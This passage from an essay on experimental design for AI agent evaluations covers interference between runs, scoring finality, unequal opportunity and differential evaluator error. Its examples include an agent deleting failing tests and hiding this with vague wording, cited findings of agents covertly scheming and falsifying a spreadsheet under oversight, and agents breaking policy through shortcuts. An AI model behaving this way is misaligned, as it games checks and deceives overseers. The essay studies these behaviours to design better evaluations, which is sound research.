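Interference can also hide an effect that exists. In another invented version, the notice really does lower the deletion rate from 22% to 12% when each run has its own workspace. This time, runs from both arms share workspaces in random order. Some silent runs leave removal scripts, and 60% of the notice runs find one. These exposed runs delete the test 22% of the time, just as if they had never seen the notice. Scripts don't change the silent runs. The notice arm's rate becomes

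$$0.4 \times 12\% + 0.6 \times 22\% = 18\%$$

The difference between the arms is now −4 points instead of −10.

The −4 is still a causal effect, though it answers a different question. Owusu and Avila Márquez show that, under interference, the standard comparison of two groups can be split into two parts:

$$\text{comparison} = E[\,Y_i(a, \mathbf{D}_{-i}) - Y_i(b, \mathbf{D}_{-i})\,] + \text{bias}$$

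**D**₋ᵢ stands for the conditions that the other runs actually get. The expectation is an average direct effect, the average effect of changing one run's condition while its neighbours' conditions stay the same. Each term in the bias is the strength of the interference multiplied by a measure of how much the distribution of neighbours' assignments differs between the two groups. If an independent coin toss decides each run's condition, notice runs and silent runs have the same mix of neighbours on average, so the bias is zero however strong the interference is.

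So −4 points is the right figure for adding the notice to one run in a workspace where half the runs are silent. A company that plans to give every agent the notice needs the −10-point figure.

The bias appears when a run's own condition predicts its neighbours' conditions. With one workspace per arm, all of a run's neighbours are in its own condition. Pairing a silent run with a notice run on the same task can cause the opposite problem. If the two share a folder, each run's neighbour is always in the other condition. It's safer to pair runs by task but give each run its own copy of the project.

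In a simulation based on data about temporary-agency workers in Tuscany, Owusu and Avila Márquez measured how large the bias could become. The true direct effect of an agency job on the chance of a permanent contract was 18 percentage points. The average bias was zero when workers took up agency jobs independently, 1.2 points when whole postcode areas took them up together, and 15.8 points when a strong regional shock moved many people at once. Researchers usually can't tell from real data how dependent the assignments were, because they see only one set of them. The designers of an AI evaluation are better placed to know, because they write the code that assigns the conditions.

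### Carryover in a controlled replay

In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) built a small system in which they could switch carryover between runs on and off. They used tasks and tools from AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, and replayed a fixed list of tool calls without a model. Any change in the results therefore had to come from how they arranged the runs.

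In each pair, run A sends a local service a request to write a value. The service acknowledges the request and applies the write after a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. Run B starts with fresh task files, but the service can keep its state from one run to the next. B succeeds if the service still holds B's initial value when B is scored. With four delays, five schedules and ten repetitions, each arrangement has 200 pairs.

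| Arrangement | Pairs in which A changed B's scored value |
|---|---|
| A and B share the service's state | 150 of 200 |
| Each run stores its value under a separate key | 0 of 200 |
| The researchers wait for A's write to finish, then restore and check the initial value | 0 of 200 |
| A writes nothing | 0 of 200 |
| B runs before A | 0 of 200 |

The 150 affected pairs were exactly those with a delay above zero. With no delay, A's write finished early and B's set-up overwrote it. As Casheekar and Tangirala point out, the 75% figure therefore reflects the choice of delays, three of which were above zero, and doesn't measure how common carryover is in real benchmarks. The replay does show that fresh task files and a new run number aren't enough to prevent carryover if a service outside the folder keeps data from the last run.

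Other evaluators can also reverse the order of runs to test whether one affects another. If B's result changes when A goes first, something is passing from A to B. A real agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so the test needs many repetitions in each order. A simpler version is to compare the first run in each fresh workspace with the later ones.

### Scoring before an action has finished

The replay also tested what Casheekar and Tangirala call outcome finality. An outcome is final when no later event can change the result the evaluators claim. Many evaluations score the state of the environment when the agent stops, although a process it started may still be running.

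When the researchers scored run A's write immediately, they recorded 50 successes in 200 trials, and all 50 successes had zero delay. When they waited for the same writes to finish, they recorded 200 successes. In a third version, they cancelled any pending write and confirmed the cancellation, which turned the other 150 trials into definite failures. In a control where each write finished before the call returned, the immediate and final scores agreed in all 600 trials.

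Neither 50 nor 200 is wrong in itself. "The value was there when the agent stopped" and "the write eventually succeeded" are different outcomes, and researchers have to choose between them before they score. A comparison becomes unreliable if the gap between the two outcomes differs between arms. Suppose the agent eventually deletes the failing test in 22% of runs with or without the notice. The notice makes it more likely to hand the deletion to a background job, and in 10% of notice runs that job is still waiting when the evaluator checks. Immediate scoring would then give 12% with the notice and 22% without it, another false effect of −10 points.

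Checking that a run's score is final is different from checking that the run can't affect later ones. If run A deletes a project's failing test, waiting for the deletion to finish settles A's score, but the next run may still inherit the project without that test. Giving each run a separate copy of the project would protect the next run even if A's score remained uncertain.

The scoring program can also change the environment. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes an audit of an agent benchmark whose test program altered the state it was supposed to grade, because a step to restore that state was missing. This raised the recorded success rate from 65.5% to 94.3%. Correcting the error lowered each agent's score by 24 to 34 points and changed the order at the top of the ranking. Scoring the same run twice is enough to detect this kind of error.

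Published documentation often leaves these matters open. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public documents for ten agent benchmarks and similar protocols:

| What the documents explain | Fully | Partly | Not at all | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluators reset or deliberately keep between runs | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| What happens to unfinished operations | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Why runs count as separate | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

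For example, RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, lets agents run background processes, but its documents don't state what happens to any still running when time runs out. OSWorld restores a virtual computer before each task, but its documents don't cover services outside that machine. One reviewer did all the coding. The researchers chose the ten protocols deliberately, so the counts don't describe benchmarks in general. The evaluators may also have safeguards they didn't document.

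### Shared sessions, shared judges and shared models

A shared chat session can connect two runs, which is easy to overlook because there is no shared folder. Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, compared a structured review protocol with a short, plain request as ways of asking a language model to find defects in code. A quality engineer had already identified eight problems in the five files under review. Kwon ran both conditions in the same AI session, with the structured review first. The structured review fully identified two of the eight problems, and the plain request fully identified none.

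The contrast almost disappeared when Kwon repeated the comparison in independent sessions. Over three passes through the files, the structured review found 6 of 24 possible hits and the plain request found 5. An earlier repetition in independent sessions had also reversed which approach reported more defects. The structured review reported 49 defects and the plain request 47 in the shared session, compared with 45 and 64 in independent sessions.

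The whole change can't be attributed to the shared session, because the two comparisons differed in other ways. Only the original grader knew which condition had produced each answer. The later comparison also used three passes instead of one, and the provider may have changed the model without changing its name. The total numbers of reported defects are somewhat better evidence about the session's effect, since counting defects doesn't require judging which are correct. A model with 49 findings already in its conversation might repeat them or avoid them, and nobody could predict which from the design. Kwon no longer treats the original 25% and 0% as a comparative result. A later pre-registered test of 184 runs also found no advantage for the structured protocol.

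People who work under both conditions create a similar problem. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, consider judges who see a computer-generated risk score for some defendants but not others. In the Wisconsin trial they discuss, one judge saw the score only for even-numbered cases. If judges rely more on a score they see often, showing it in one case affects their decisions in others.

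In one of Raji and Liu's models, a judge follows the score with probability *b* + *as* when it disagrees with the judge's own view. Here *s* is the share of earlier cases that came with a score, *b* is the judge's basic willingness to follow it, and *a* measures how much exposure adds. If following the score would change the average decision by ρ, the estimates under two designs are approximately

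$$\text{half of each judge's cases: } \left(b + \tfrac{a}{2}\right)\rho \qquad\qquad \text{all or none of a judge's cases: } (b + a)\,\rho$$

With invented values of *b* = 0.3, *a* = 0.4 and ρ = 0.5, randomising by case gives an effect of 25 percentage points and the other design gives 35. Randomising by case therefore understates the effect of the court adopting the score for everyone. In another of their models, judges tire of high-risk warnings as these accumulate, and randomising by case overstates the effect.

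Raji and Liu also explain why a standard permutation test for spillover could miss the problem. The test reorders the cases but doesn't change the share of cases with a score, which is what influences the judge. Their evidence is proofs and simulations that build on the Wisconsin data, so it shows how such a bias would work, but not how prone real judges are to it. The same reasoning applies to developers who alternate between tasks with and without an AI tool, and to graders who read runs from both arms.

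Training experiments often have a stronger kind of sharing. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) studies methods for telling whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It treats the record's inclusion as a causal treatment and the method's score for that record as the outcome. The cleanest experiment trains a separate model for each record, but this takes far too much compute for large models. A design that needs less compute trains one model and uses a coin toss for each of *n* records to decide whether to include it. Whether each record is included then affects the one model that produces all *n* outcomes.

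The independent coin tosses still identify an average effect, as they did in the workspaces. However, adding more records doesn't guarantee that the estimate approaches it, because all the outcomes depend on a single trained model. Even and colleagues bound the error, with high probability, by a quantity of the order

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}} + \alpha\sqrt{n} + \beta\sqrt{n}$$

where α limits how much replacing one training record can change the model's average error on fresh data, and β limits the change in its error on any other training record. Both have to shrink faster than 1/√*n*. With 10,000 records, the middle term is 0.01 if α is 0.0001, but it is 1 if α is 0.01. The outcomes themselves lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1 is useless. In a test with simple regression models, the single training run gave almost the same results as many separate runs. The required stability is harder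 to guarantee for large neural networks, although the paper gives conditions under which it holds.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most complete remedy is to isolate each run, giving it its own files, accounts, credentials and services and preventing anything it creates from reaching another run. In the invented study with mixed workspaces, this would restore the −10 points. Isolation takes computing power and set-up time, and it can make the test less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access to measure what a capable attacker could do. Closing the connection would have separated the runs more reliably, but it would have changed the conditions under study.

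Verified reset reuses one environment, restoring it between runs. It needs fewer machines but more time, because each run has to wait for the previous one's operations to finish. If a write is still pending when the evaluator restores a database, it can arrive later and undo the reset. Checking the reset matters as much as performing it, but researchers can check only the resources they know about. Casheekar and Tangirala propose an "open-effects record", which lists every operation or resource that may outlast a run, its current status and the other runs it could reach. They warn that an empty list doesn't prove that nothing is left.

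When runs have to share something, researchers can assign conditions by cluster. They randomly divide many workspaces between the arms, and every run in a workspace gets the same condition. This would also give −10 in the invented mixed study, because notice runs would no longer meet scripts from silent runs. The estimate is less precise, however, because 1,200 runs in 40 workspaces provide only 40 independent assignments. The result also describes whole groups under one policy, including any effects the runs in a group have on each other.

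A two-stage trial can separate the direct and indirect effects, but it needs enough groups under each policy and enough runs within each group. The idea originated in vaccine research, but *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* notes that such trials are rarely conducted or justified there.

Grouped analysis takes the fewest resources because it requires no new runs. Researchers treat each set of connected runs as one observation. In the replay, this turned 400 rows of data into 200 pairs, but A still changed B in 150 of them. Grouping can make the interval reflect the uncertainty correctly, but it doesn't change what the study estimates, so the estimate of −4 points from the mixed workspaces would stay the same. If each arm has only one workspace, grouping leaves one observation per arm, and researchers can't estimate how much workspaces vary.

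Researchers can sometimes accept carryover if they make an assumption about its form. *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* (2026) covers programs whose measured performance depends on what ran before them. It assumes that the leftover state shifts every program's result by the same amount, so the difference between two programs stays constant. If both programs also run in each state equally often, the shifts cancel out. The assumption may be reasonable for a server that slows down during the day. It would fail for the removal scripts in the mixed workspaces, which changed the notice runs but not the silent runs.

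Isolating runs is usually worth the effort when the question is about an agent working alone, because the other remedies either require knowing how runs affect one another or answer a question about groups.

### When interaction is the subject

Sometimes researchers want to measure the influence that isolation would remove. A company might have five agents working on one project and want to know whether giving one of them a logging notice makes the whole team more careful. The notice's indirect effect on the other four agents is then part of the estimand. Researchers should randomise whole teams, let the agents share files as they normally would, and count each team as one observation. Testing whether a team does better than a single agent requires a different pair of conditions.

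The same applies to an assistant that keeps its memory between sessions. Casheekar and Tangirala treat its continuing stream of sessions as the unit. A hundred sessions with one such assistant are therefore one history, and wiping its memory after each session would mean studying a different assistant. To learn how a notice affects such assistants, researchers need many separate histories, some that begin with the notice and some that don't.

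## Unequal opportunity to show the behaviour

An agent can delete a failing test only if there is one. So far, every project in the invented study has started with a failing test, so every run has had the same opportunity to delete one. In many evaluations, some runs never reach an opportunity, meaning a point at which the behaviour of interest could occur. If one arm reaches more opportunities than the other, it will usually show more of the behaviour, even when the agent is equally willing in both.

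Opportunity can become unequal in two ways. The researchers may give one arm more steps, tools or chances to delete a test, in which case they have changed more than the notice and can't credit the result to it alone. Alternatively, the notice may itself reduce the agent's chances to delete a test. The resulting drop in deletions is then part of the notice's total effect, but it isn't evidence that the agent became less willing to delete one.

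### When the design gives one arm more openings

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the notice does nothing and the agent has a 1% chance of deleting the failing test at each step. The program that inserts the notice also slows the agent down, so notice runs get through 13 steps before the time limit and silent runs get through 25. The chance of a deletion within *n* steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 12% for 13 steps and 22% for 25. The researchers would find the usual difference of −10 points, all of it due to the delay. Adding the same delay to the silent arm would remove it. (Whether two systems should have equal budgets is a separate question, about which pair to compare.)

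Differences in the available actions are harder to correct. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 pairs of situations in which an agent is about to make a particular tool call, such as uploading a file. The situations in each pair differ in one fact that makes the call safe or unsafe, such as whether a policy permits the upload. The score is the share of safe cases in which the model makes the call minus the share of unsafe cases in which it does, so a higher score means the safety fact has more influence. In one version the model could only make the call or stop, while in another it could also do something else.

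Restricting the choice of actions raised the score by 20.4 points for DeepSeek, 13.1 for Qwen and 3.7 for GLM. It lowered the score by 6.3 points for Gemma and 4.3 for Mistral, and made almost no difference for MiniMax. No single correction can therefore convert results from one set of actions to the other. The models chose one of the extra actions in only 111 of the experiment's 43,200 responses. An option can thus change the behaviour of a model that almost never takes it, and checking which actions the models used would not have revealed this effect.

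The experiment also varied how the choice was presented. Framing it as a checkpoint, with cues that only a decision was wanted, raised the score for all six models by 8.4 to 29.3 points. When asked for a verdict instead of an action, DeepSeek judged that 53.3% of the unsafe calls should be blocked, yet it made 89.2% of them when it was free to act. These results cover only the model's first response, before any tool runs, so they don't show how a longer run would end.

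Removing tools can have equally unpredictable effects. In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, a summary of their 2026 paper *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues count a run as scheming if the agent covertly takes a misaligned action. Gemini 3 Pro schemed in 59% of runs when its prompt included a passage from a commercial browser agent's prompt. It schemed in 7% without its file-editing tool, but in 63% without any tools. Anyone using the number of tools to measure opportunity would have expected the lowest rate when the agent had none.

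Researchers sometimes vary the opportunity on purpose. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that broke a stated policy. In one task, for example, models could cover a budget shortfall by taking credits from another team without approval. In one of the eight variants, the official procedure could not succeed, so models could finish the task only by breaking the policy. They used the shortcut 15.7 percentage points more often in this variant than in the baseline, equivalent to 33 more of the 210 runs. Raising the stakes had no comparable effect.

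The shortcut was also available in the baseline variant, but the agents rarely needed it. When the official procedure worked, they completed 98.9% of the valid runs. In the transcripts, agents usually tried the official procedure first and turned to the shortcut only after it had stalled. A low rate of shortcut use in the baseline variant is therefore little evidence of what an agent will do when the official procedure fails. Even when that procedure was blocked, most agents stopped before finishing, and they completed only 12.0% of the tasks.

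A variant in which the shortcut was permitted but useless supports this reading. Agents took the shortcut 7.6 points less often in that variant than when it was both permitted and useful, so they weren't simply choosing it for its own sake. In a small follow-up, two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. An approved way to report the problem reduced this to 4 of 18, but so did a plain reminder of the policy. The reporting option may have helped only because it also reminded the agent of the rule.

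### When the condition changes how often an opening arises

In another invented version of the logging study, the agent has to add a feature to a project whose tests all pass. A test fails only if the agent's changes break something. The notice makes the agent work more carefully, so a test fails in 240 of the 600 notice runs and 440 of the 600 silent runs. The agent again deletes a test in 72 notice runs and 132 silent runs.

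| Denominator | Notice | Silent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 72/600 = 12% | 132/600 = 22% | −10 points |
| Runs with a failing test | 72/240 = 30% | 132/440 = 30% | 0 |

Random assignment still identifies the difference of −10 points. A company that only wants fewer deleted tests can use this figure, since preventing breakages also prevents deletions. But the figure doesn't support the claim that the notice made the agent more honest when a test failed. The second row doesn't rule that claim out either, although it seems to.

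Comparing the safety of automated cars also requires a denominator, such as miles driven. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses two public sources of data in the United States. California has collected reports of disengagements, in which a car's automated system stops driving during a test, and a federal order requires companies to report certain crashes. A company whose cars drive more miles has more opportunities to produce either kind of event, so a count alone can't rank companies by safety.

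Dividing crashes by miles driven helps, and one study that Lin and colleagues cite did this for 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo cars carrying only passengers. But a mile on an empty motorway offers fewer chances of a crash than a mile through a crowded city centre, so Lin and colleagues want comparisons to account for geography, road type and operating conditions as well. Steps or tokens are similarly rough denominators for an agent, because an agent can spend a thousand steps on work that gives it no opportunity to show the behaviour.

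Counting failing tests is more precise than counting steps, but the number of failing tests depends partly on the notice. The number of runs does not, because researchers fix it before the study begins.

### Why equal rates do not show equal willingness

Random assignment makes the full arms comparable, but not the subsets in which a test failed (240 notice runs and 440 silent runs). The agent is more careful in the notice runs and avoids the easy breakages, so its remaining failures there may come from harder projects, where it is more likely to cheat.

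Social scientists call this post-treatment bias. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, list three common ways researchers introduce it: controlling for a variable the treatment may have affected, dropping observations based on such a variable, and analysing only a subset defined by one. Dividing deletions by failing tests is an example of the third.

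Coppock (2019) describes a study in which researchers emailed election officials to ask how to vote, using either a Latino name or a white non-Latino one. Officials answered 70.5% of emails with white names and 64.8% of emails with Latino names. The researchers then compared how friendly the replies were. But some officials may answer only emails with white names, so their replies count only towards the average friendliness for white names. If those officials tend to be curt, their replies lower that average and hide some of the unfriendliness towards Latino names.

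Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed principal stratification to restore a fair comparison. It groups units by what would happen to them under *both* treatments. As *Hard, harder, hardest* explains, the treatment can't move a unit between these groups, so group membership works like a characteristic measured before the study began. Assignment is still random within each group. A difference between treatments within one group is therefore a causal effect, as *Informed decision‐making* points out.

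In the invented study, a task can have a failing test under both conditions, only in silence, only with the notice, or under neither. We assume for now that each task behaves the same way every time and that the notice never creates a failing test, so no task has one only with the notice. The 240 notice runs with a failing test must then all come from tasks where a test fails under both conditions. Random assignment gives the silent arm about 240 such tasks too, so its other 200 runs with a failing test must come from tasks where a test fails only in silence. The remaining 160 tasks in each arm never produce a failing test.

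Medical researchers use the same reasoning when patients die before their outcome can be measured. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* assumes that telecare never shortens an older person's life. Under this assumption, anyone who survives without telecare would also have survived with it, but the survivors who receive telecare are a mixture of people it saved and people who would have lived anyway.

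Patients who die have no quality of life to compare, and Junni Zhang and Donald Rubin treated such outcomes as undefined instead of missing. *Estimating the palliative effect of percutaneous endoscopic gastrostomy in an observational registry*, a study of feeding tubes, follows this approach and estimates the effect only among patients who would survive with or without the tube. Statisticians call this the survivor average causal effect. The matching quantity in the agent study is the notice's effect on the 240 tasks where a test fails with or without the notice, because on the other tasks the agent has a choice under at most one condition.

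The notice arm shows this group's deletion rate directly: 72 of 240, or 30%. The silent arm doesn't, because nobody knows how its 132 deletions divide between the 240 tasks that fail either way and the 200 that fail only in silence. Writing *s* and *t* for the silent deletion rates in these two groups gives

$$240s + 200t = 132$$

Every solution with *s* and *t* between 0 and 1 fits the data equally well:

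| Silent rate where a test fails either way (*s*) | Silent rate where a test fails only in silence (*t*) | Effect of the notice where a test fails either way |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 30 − 0 = +30 points |
| 30% | 30% | 30 − 30 = 0 |
| 55% | 0% | 30 − 55 = −25 points |

The notice may have made the agent much more honest when a test failed, much less honest, or neither. The equal rates of 30% are consistent with all three possibilities, and running more tasks would not narrow the range of possible effects.

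The range is wide because the notice prevented so many failing tests that only 240 of the 440 silent openings (55%) belong to the group researchers want to compare. The gap was much smaller for the emails. If every official who would answer a Latino name would also answer a white one, then 64.8/70.5, or 92%, of the replies to white names come from officials who would answer either. If half of the replies to white names were friendly (an invented figure), the rate among those officials would lie between 46% and 54%. Comparing only the emails that received replies is therefore still biased, but the possible error is modest.

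Further assumptions can narrow the range. Tests that fail despite the agent's care are probably harder to repair, so the agent may be at least as likely to delete them. If *s* is no smaller than *t*, then *s* must be at least 30%, and the effect lies between −25 points and zero. Dropping an assumption widens the range. If the notice could create failing tests on up to 160 tasks, as few as 80 tasks would have a failing test with or without it, and the effect could be anywhere from −100 to +90 points.

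Researchers can also calculate the range separately for large and small projects, or for any other feature they recorded before assignment. Asking people questions before a treatment avoids post-treatment bias but may change how they react to the treatment, a trade-off that *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses. An evaluator can usually avoid influencing an agent in this way by questioning a separate copy of it.

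Some statisticians object to principal strata altogether. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* cites the criticism that nobody can see which stratum a patient belongs to when choosing a treatment. Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen made a similar point on a panel at the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*. His example was a vaccine's effect on the amount of virus in people who would catch HIV whether or not they were vaccinated. Researchers can't identify these people in the trial or in the next population. Devan Mehrotra replied that his team had used such a group for the main analysis of a major trial of a vaccine that was unlikely to prevent infection.

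The objection has less force for agents, because evaluators can run one task under both conditions. If a task nearly always behaves the same way, a few repetitions will show which group it belongs to, and the researchers can then compare deletions within that group. If a failing test appears in some runs but not others, repetition shows only how often it appears. The bounds then apply to runs and require a further assumption about how a task's two potential runs are related. In either case, the group matters only for a claim about willingness. A company deciding whether to install the notice should look at all 600 runs in each arm.

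### Comparing only the runs that used a skill

The same difficulty arises when measuring whether an agent's tools help it. In *Skill Following* (Cho and Park, 2026), agents could search a small library of skills, documents that explain how to do a kind of task. A common method is to compare the tasks on which an agent retrieved a skill with those on which it didn't, but this mostly measures which tasks the agent chose to search on.

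Cho and Park therefore ran every task a second time without the library and compared the two runs on only the tasks where the first run had retrieved a skill. On one sample of 80 programming tasks, Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite scored 6.2 percentage points higher on tasks with a retrieved skill than on tasks without one. But on the tasks with a retrieved skill, it scored 15.6 points lower with the library than without it. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the differences were +31.6 and −9.1 points. Over three samples of programming tasks, the two methods gave differences in opposite directions for 5, 6 and 3 of the 13 models with enough data.

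Pairing by task still leaves differences between runs on the same task, as Zhang shows by splitting the paired comparison into three parts. Y₁ is the score of the run with the library, Y₀ is the score of the run without it, R₁ = 1 means that the first run retrieved a skill, and μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) are the average scores over many runs on task *x*:

$$E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid R_1 = 1] = \underbrace{E[\mu_1(x) - \mu_0(x) \mid R_1 = 1]}_{\text{effect of access on these tasks}} + \underbrace{E[Y_1 - \mu_1(x) \mid R_1 = 1]}_{\text{selection of library runs}} - \underbrace{E[Y_0 - \mu_0(x) \mid R_1 = 1]}_{\text{selection of paired runs}}$$

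If an agent searches the library mainly after an early mistake, the runs that retrieve a skill are already going worse than usual. The middle term is then negative, and the skill may look harmful even if it had no effect.

In Zhang's example, a fair coin toss decides whether each run succeeds, the library has no effect, and the agent retrieves a skill exactly when its run is going to succeed. All the runs that retrieve a skill succeed, compared with half of the independent runs they are paired with, so the library appears to raise success by 50 percentage points. If both runs in a pair depend on the same coin toss, the apparent effect is zero. Cho and Park gave both runs in a pair the same random seed, but nobody knows how far that linked the chance events in them, so the size and direction of any bias are unknown.

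One of Cho and Park's own checks makes selection a serious possibility. They replaced the skills with irrelevant ones, misleading ones and meaningless filler text, and the paired difference stayed negative every time. For DeepSeek-V3.2 it was −15.9 points with the normal skills, −15.1 with irrelevant ones and −9.1 with misleading ones. The content of the skills therefore can't be the whole explanation. Any retrieved text may distract the model, or the agent may search when it is already in trouble. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

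Cho and Park acknowledge in their limitations that the measure isn't an unbiased causal effect, but in their conclusion they present it as isolating the "true causal impact" of retrieved knowledge. It is better to treat the measure as a warning that something goes wrong in runs where the agent retrieves a skill. Finding out whether the skill caused the problem would require randomizing, at the moment of retrieval, whether the agent receives the document.

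### Holding the opening fixed

The most direct way to study willingness is to give both arms the same opportunity to show the behaviour. The original version of the logging study did this by starting every project with a failing test. Evaluators can also let a silent run continue until a test fails, save its complete state, and restart it many times with and without the notice, so that every restarted run faces the same failing test in the same code. However, this method measures the effect of a notice that arrives at that moment, so it misses the breakages that an earlier notice would have prevented.

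Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, kept the opportunity fixed in a test of whether agents score well because they come across the answer. They used 135 questions whose answers require combining facts from Wikipedia, and three conditions:

- CLEAN contains only the information that the benchmark is meant to provide.
- GOLD adds a sentence with the correct answer to one of the sources.
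- SHAM adds the same sentence with a wrong answer of the same type and about the same length.

GOLD adds a sentence containing the right answer and SHAM adds one containing a wrong answer, so an agent has the same opportunity to find the added sentence in both. Comparing GOLD with CLEAN, which has no added sentence, would mix the effect of the right answer with the effect of having an extra claim to read. Across three models, agents scored 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher in GOLD than in SHAM, so their success depended on the answer supplied. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the wrong answer in SHAM can mislead an agent that would otherwise have been right. The questions came from one dataset and tended to have short answers, and the results don't measure how often agents find leaked answers in ordinary benchmarks.

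Luo and Peng also compared GOLD with SHAM on only the questions that the model had failed in CLEAN. This selection doesn't cause post-treatment bias, because the CLEAN run was separate and neither added sentence could affect its results. Selecting the questions on which the agent found the added sentence would have been riskier.

Even when the arms offer the same opportunity to show the behaviour, the agent may notice it more readily in one of them. Hopman and colleagues varied oversight in a scenario where an agent prepares a spreadsheet of possible savings and the cheapest option involves deleting the agent itself. The agent can falsify the figures whether or not anyone mentions checking them. With the same Gemini agent and borrowed prompt passage, telling the agent that the user would read the spreadsheet later sometimes raised the rate of scheming, by up to 25%. In its written reasoning,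 the agent treated the announcement as a reminder that it could still edit the file before the review.

The announcement caused the increase in this agent, but that doesn't show that oversight makes agents more willing to deceive. The explanation relies on written reasoning, which may not reveal why a model acted, and on results from one model, with a prompt chosen because it produced a lot of scheming. Researchers could test the explanation by telling the agent in both arms that the spreadsheet remains editable. If the difference disappeared, the likely cause would be the announcement's reminder that the agent could edit the spreadsheet. A logging notice that mentioned deleted files might likewise give the agent the idea of deleting one.

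### What to log and report

Researchers should define what counts as an opportunity to show the behaviour before they see the data, in terms that a program can check. "A test fails after the agent has changed the code" is much easier to apply consistently than "the agent is tempted to cheat". Each run's record should include the number of opportunities, the step at which each appeared, what the agent did next, and whether it had seen the failure, since an agent that never runs the tests may not know that one has failed.

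Runs with several openings need an extra rule. An agent that deletes the first failing test may meet fewer failures afterwards, so later openings depend on earlier choices. The simplest solution is to report the response to the first opening separately. (Unequal numbers of attempts at a task also affect how scores combine into one number.)

A report on the invented study could present its results like this, with the differences in percentage points:

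| Measure | Notice | Silent | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a failing test | 40% | 73% | −33 | −39 to −28 |
| Deletions per run | 12% | 22% | −10 | −14 to −6 |
| Deletions per run with a failing test | 30% | 30% | 0 | −7 to +7 |
| Deletions on tasks where a test fails either way | 30% | 0% to 55% | −25 to +30 | −36 to +36 |

The first two rows give effects of the notice. The third row describes only the runs that reached an opening, and readers could easily conclude from its narrow interval that willingness hardly changed. The fourth row does concern willingness, but it needs a note stating the assumption that the notice never creates a failing test.

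## When the evaluator errs differently in the two conditions

Two arms can get different scores even when the agent has the same opportunities and behaves the same way in both. In another invented version of the logging study, the agent deletes the failing test in 20% of runs in each arm. The evaluator is a language model that reads the agent's closing summary and decides whether the agent deleted the test. The agent writes plainly that it removed a failing test in the silent arm, but in the notice arm it writes that it tidied up the test suite, which the evaluator often fails to recognise as a deletion. The researchers record deletions in 22% of silent runs and 12% of notice runs, although the notice changed only the agent's wording.

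### How scoring errors become a difference

Two numbers describe the mistakes an evaluator makes on a yes-or-no score. Its sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real deletions that it flags. Its false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of honest runs that it flags by mistake. (Many papers report specificity instead, which is 1 − *f*.) If the true deletion rate is *p*, the flagged runs are a share *s* of the deletions plus a share *f* of the honest runs:

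$$\text{observed rate} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

In the invented study, the notice lowers both *s* and *f*:

| | Silence | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Real deletions | 120 | 120 |
| Deletions flagged | 108 (*s* = 0.90) | 60 (*s* = 0.50) |
| Honest runs | 480 | 480 |
| Honest runs flagged | 24 (*f* = 0.05) | 12 (*f* = 0.025) |
| All flagged runs | 132 of 600 (22%) | 72 of 600 (12%) |

If *s* and *f* were the same in both arms, subtracting one observed rate from the other would give

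$$\text{observed difference} = (s - f) \times \text{true difference}$$

Equal errors therefore shrink a real difference but can't create one. They keep its sign as long as the evaluator flags deletions more often than honest runs. With *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.05, a true difference of 10 points becomes 8.5. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) notes that if the factor *s* − *f* is the same for every change a team tests, all the measured effects shrink by the same proportion and the team can still compare them.

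Differential error, meaning error whose rate differs between the arms, is much less predictable. In these invented cases it creates, hides and reverses an effect (each cell gives silence first, then notice):

| | True rates | *s* | *f* | Observed rates | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error | 22%, 12% | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.05, 0.05 | 23.7%, 15.2% | −8.5 points |
| Effect created | 20%, 20% | 0.90, 0.50 | 0.05, 0.025 | 22%, 12% | −10 points |
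| Effect hidden | 22%, 12% | 0.51, 0.90 | 0.05, 0.05 | 15.1%, 15.2% | about 0 |
| Effect reversed | 22%, 12% | 0.40, 0.90 | 0.05, 0.05 | 12.7%, 15.2% | +2.5 points |

The last two cases could arise if the notice made the agent report its deletions more openly, so that the evaluator caught more of them.

A single accuracy figure doesn't reveal any of this. The evaluator in the main example is right on 91% of the 1,200 runs, which most researchers would consider respectable. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found a similar problem in real data. Six models answered questions about nonexistent films, cities and scientists under six kinds of prompt, and an automatic scorer recorded whether each answer made an unsupported claim. In a balanced audit of 288 answers, the scorer agreed with the reference labels on 92%, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6%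 under one prompt to 33.3% under another. Each prompt had only 48 audited answers, and a test for equal false-positive rates gave p = 0.11, so chance could explain much of that range.

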